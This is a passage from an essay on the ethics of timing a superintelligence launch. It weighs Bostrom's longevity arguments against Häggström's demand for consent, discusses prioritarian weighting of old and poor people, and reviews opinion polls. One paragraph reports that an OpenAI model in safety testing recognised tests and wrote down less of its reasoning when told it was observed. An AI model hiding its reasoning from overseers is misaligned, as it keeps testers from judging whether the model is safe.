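Harris, Jonas and Callahan all have grounds to object if an official blocks a finished cancer drug that is safe and works. Harris argues for a duty to prevent harm, which applies directly. Jonas and Callahan were writing about how hard to search for treatments, and neither gives any reason to keep an existing one from a patient.

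Jonas, Callahan and Harris disagree more about whether a society may decline to fund risky research. If a laboratory hoped to cure cancer with an engineered virus that might escape, Jonas and Callahan would let a society spend its money on something else. Harris starts from a duty to support research, but that duty depends on the balance of risks and benefits. If the virus would probably kill more people than the cure would save, the duty to prevent harm is a reason to refuse to fund it.

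A compulsory pause in AI goes further than withholding funding, because it stops companies from searching for a cure with their own money, but not as far as blocking a finished cure. It is most like shutting down the virus laboratory, and in that case Harris's argument supports whichever course saves more people. Jonas's argument supports a pause less than it first appears to. He allowed that a raging epidemic might justify measures that ordinary progress does not, and the 40 million deaths a year that AI could prevent, on the optimistic estimate, would be far worse than most epidemics.

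The distinction between harming and failing to help also applies to the launch itself. A company that launches a system that kills everyone has killed them, whereas people who delay a cure have, at most, let patients die, on the critic's view. Suppose a year's delay loses 40 million lives and cuts launch risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves an expected 8.2 million. If all deaths count equally, the delay is a mistake, but it is right if causing a death is more than about five times as bad as failing to prevent one. Even if Barnett persuaded everyone that a pause is a harm, the patients' deaths would only count as much as deaths caused by the launch, not more.

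### May anyone gamble with everyone's life?

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, expects any sane passenger to decline.

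The example is less helpful on consent than it looks, because the jump is a bad gamble. A passenger with 40 years to live would lose 146 days on average from a 1% risk of death, so jumping to save five minutes would be foolish even if everyone in the car agreed. An AI launch might offer centuries of life, so the harder case is a gamble with good expected results for people who don't want to take it.

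Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably add years to the patient's life. If the comparison holds, showing that a launch would raise life expectancy isn't enough to justify it.

Häggström made the demand for consent explicit in his 2026 critique of Bostrom's paper, complaining that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, so he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects most people to find the question absurd. He calls it paternalism to launch AI on the grounds that people misjudge their own interests, and he rejects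 paternalism that might kill everybody, though not all paternalism.

Bostrom does warn at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best date, all things considered, depends on important factors he leaves out. Consent could be one of them.

The obvious reply to Häggström is that delay causes deaths too. A patient who dies in 2039, a year before the cure, never agreed to the pause. Medicine usually avoids this conflict by letting each person choose, so one patient can join a trial of a dangerous drug while another stays out. But an 80-year-old can't accept the risk of an AI launch without imposing it on everyone else. Whether people decide to launch or wait, some will bear a risk they would have refused, so a rule requiring unanimous consent would forbid both choices.

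Häggström's demand therefore needs a reason to treat waiting as the default. One good reason is that people can reverse a decision to wait, but not a launch that causes extinction. Those who lose a vote for an early launch can win a later one, although someone with six months to live may die before it is held. Another possible reason is that nobody inflicts the deaths from disease, but this appeals only to people who accept a moral distinction between killing and letting die.

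A majority vote would be an imperfect form of consent. Governments already set speed limits and license chemical plants without asking each person who might die as a result. People tend to accept this when the risk is small and they can vote the officials out. A company that launched superintelligence on its own authority could not assure people that the risk was small, and they could not vote its executives out. But a healthy majority could also vote every year for one more year of safety research, while the sick minority kept dying.

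A commenter on another forum asked Barnett who gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replied that he judges actions by their consequences and isn't persuaded that causing harm is worse than allowing it. He added that faster development should come with adequate safety measures. His reply addresses the objection to killing but not the question of who should decide. Even someone who cares only about consequences has reason to worry if the decision-makers stand to gain more than everyone else. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

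Consent also has to be informed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the safety tests on Astra, an OpenAI model. About half the time, the model could tell that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A developer who can't estimate the risk can't claim that the public has accepted a particular level of it, though people can consent to unknown dangers, as patients sometimes do when they agree to a treatment.

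### Why the old, sick and poor might want speed

Suppose that superintelligence would stop ageing, as Bostrom assumes, and that one more year of work would make its launch perfectly safe. The table shows how much launch risk a person should accept to avoid waiting that year, if they care only about living as long as possible. The calculation is not Bostrom's, and it uses the same mortality curve as the earlier examples.

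| Person | Chance of dying during the wait | Launch risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 30-year-old | 0.06% | None |
| 50-year-old | 0.34% | 0.27% |
| 70-year-old | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 80-year-old | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Patient with a 50% chance of surviving the year | 50% | 50% |

A launch with a 1% risk would be worthwhile for the 80-year-old but not for the 50-year-old, and neither could opt out of it.

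Poverty has a similar effect, because a poor person has less to lose and might gain more. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, someone with 40 years of ordinary life ahead and a 3% discount rate should accept a launch risk of up to 72% if their life would become twice as good. If it would become five times as good, they should accept up to 89%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom combines these differences with the prioritarian view, on which a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. This can change the decision about when to launch. For example, say that of 1,000 people, 100 are old and have a 2% chance of dying this year, and 900 are young and have a 0.1% chance. Launching a year earlier would save an average of 2.9 people, two old and 0.9 young. But it would also add half a percentage point to the risk that the launch kills everyone,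 which means five expected deaths, 0.5 among the old and 4.5 among the young. Waiting is therefore better if everyone counts equally. But if each old person counts three times as much as a young person, the earlier launch saves the equivalent of 6.9 young people and loses the equivalent of six, so it is better to launch early.

People in poor countries are younger on average, which might give them less reason to hurry, but Bostrom replies that they also die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Allowing for people's current ages makes the gap in remaining years much smaller but doesn't close it.

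The argument for haste is in one respect weaker for the poor than for the old, because the cures might take decades to reach poor countries, as the HPV vaccine has, while everyone would share the risk of extinction from the first day. If the cures took 20 years to arrive, many of the poor people whose interests supposedly justified the hurry would already have died. A prioritarian would then have as much reason to insist on a plan for distributing the cures as on speed.

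### Is seventy years a full life?

Giving priority to the worst off favours speed only if old people count as badly off, but someone of 80 has already lived longer than most people in history. Bostrom considers several ways to judge who is worst off. The old have the strongest claim if the measure is how few years people have left, while the young do if it is how few years they have had.

He rejects counting only the years people have already lived. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to give the ten-year-old the stronger claim, since both face the same short life. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 can probably expect the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress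 and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Counting whole lives therefore still favours an earlier launch, at least in those countries.

A different view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", leads to a much later launch date. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. On the mortality curve in the table, a 30-year-old can already expect to live 37.9 of the 40 years before turning 70. A successful launch would raise this to 39.4. If only those years count and their quality stays the same, the highest launch risk worth accepting falls from 97%, Bostrom's figure for the average person, to about 4%. People over 70 would have almost nothing to gain or lose from a launch.

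Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. If medicine restored people to full health and their friends were still alive too, he sees no reason why the years after 70 should stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and people deciding on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live.

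The study is good evidence that life after 80 is valuable to the person living it. It doesn't address a related view about fairness, that a 30-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 120. Bostrom distinguishes this "fair innings" view from the full cup in a footnote and points out that a fair share would grow if lives of 500 years became normal. But nobody lives that long yet, and an early launch would risk the ordinary lifespans of the young for a chance of making such lives normal.

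### Children and grandchildren

Old people often care more about their grandchildren than about themselves. On the same mortality curve, a 75-year-old woman would accept a launch risk of up to about 2.9% to avoid a year's wait. If she cares about four young grandchildren as much as about herself, her limit drops to about 0.5%, because the launch endangers all five of them, while waiting endangers mostly her.

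The grandchildren may care about their grandmother too. A child who would accept no risk for their own sake should accept a risk of about 1.4% if their grandmother's life matters to them as much as their own. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives is "roughly a wash". That seems right for relatives who are already alive. Häggström objects that it leaves out his concern for generations not yet born, which no opposing concern offsets and which can justify a much longer delay.

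### A patient who wants AI to slow down

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, which AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) dates to 21 June. She has a great deal to gain from a cure. At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that makes several cancers much more likely, and she is now 35 and has recently had her ovaries removed. She writes that carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother developed the disease at 45. Pierson also knows Amodei, who mentored her when both hoped to use AI to detect cancer. She nevertheless found herself hoping that OpenAI's GPT-6 would disappoint.

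Her reasons are partly factual. Like Javorsky, she thinks the need for data and trials holds back cures, so she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to stake her life on it. She says most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She adds that existing AI could do far more for medicine than it does now. Her doctoral students already describe an analysis in plain English and have AI carry it out. A slowdown limited to more capable systems would leave these tools available.

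Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but she thinks institutions aren't ready for its other effects. Her example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company feared people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days, the American government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely. In that case, better safeguards would have helped cancer researchers sooner.

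Her preference doesn't refute Bostrom's claim that the sick should want speed. He says in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests as he models them, for instance because they hold different beliefs about AI. Some made-up numbers show how much those beliefs matter. If a carrier has a 0.5% chance of dying of cancer in a given year, and a one in ten chance that launching AI a year earlier would save her, the earlier launch is worth an extra risk of at most one in 2,000. If she were certain it would save her, she could accept one in 200.

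Pierson can also speak only for herself. She has had preventive surgery and may live for decades, whereas someone with cancer that has already spread may have only months and no other treatment to try. She can reasonably say "I'd rather risk cancer," but she can't waive that patient's interest in speed. Her essay still undermines the habit of citing cancer patients as though they all wanted AI to go faster.

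### What the public wants

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to a public vote on the pace of AI, and most have been American. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80% of respondents, while 9% preferred faster development.

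The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which is a reason to look closely at its categories. The 64% includes both people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe and people who would never accept it. The first group could accept every step of the "cure for cancer" argument, including its proviso.

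In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

These results make it hard to claim that the American public has tacitly agreed to a race. But they don't show that the public has rejected the bargain in Bostrom's models, because people can say that AI is moving too fast without weighing extinction against a cure. Many may have been thinking about their jobs, the most common worry in the Anthropic survey that Teslo cites. They might also answer differently if a question mentioned a parent with Alzheimer's, or a 5% chance that everyone would die.

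Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and they are richer than most of the people who would share the risk. Bostrom has said that voters and governments usually care little about what happens to people in other countries. A poll would come closer to measuring consent if pollsters asked people in poor countries as well as rich ones, and told them roughly how dangerous the launch was, how soon the cures might reach them and how much safer it would be to wait.
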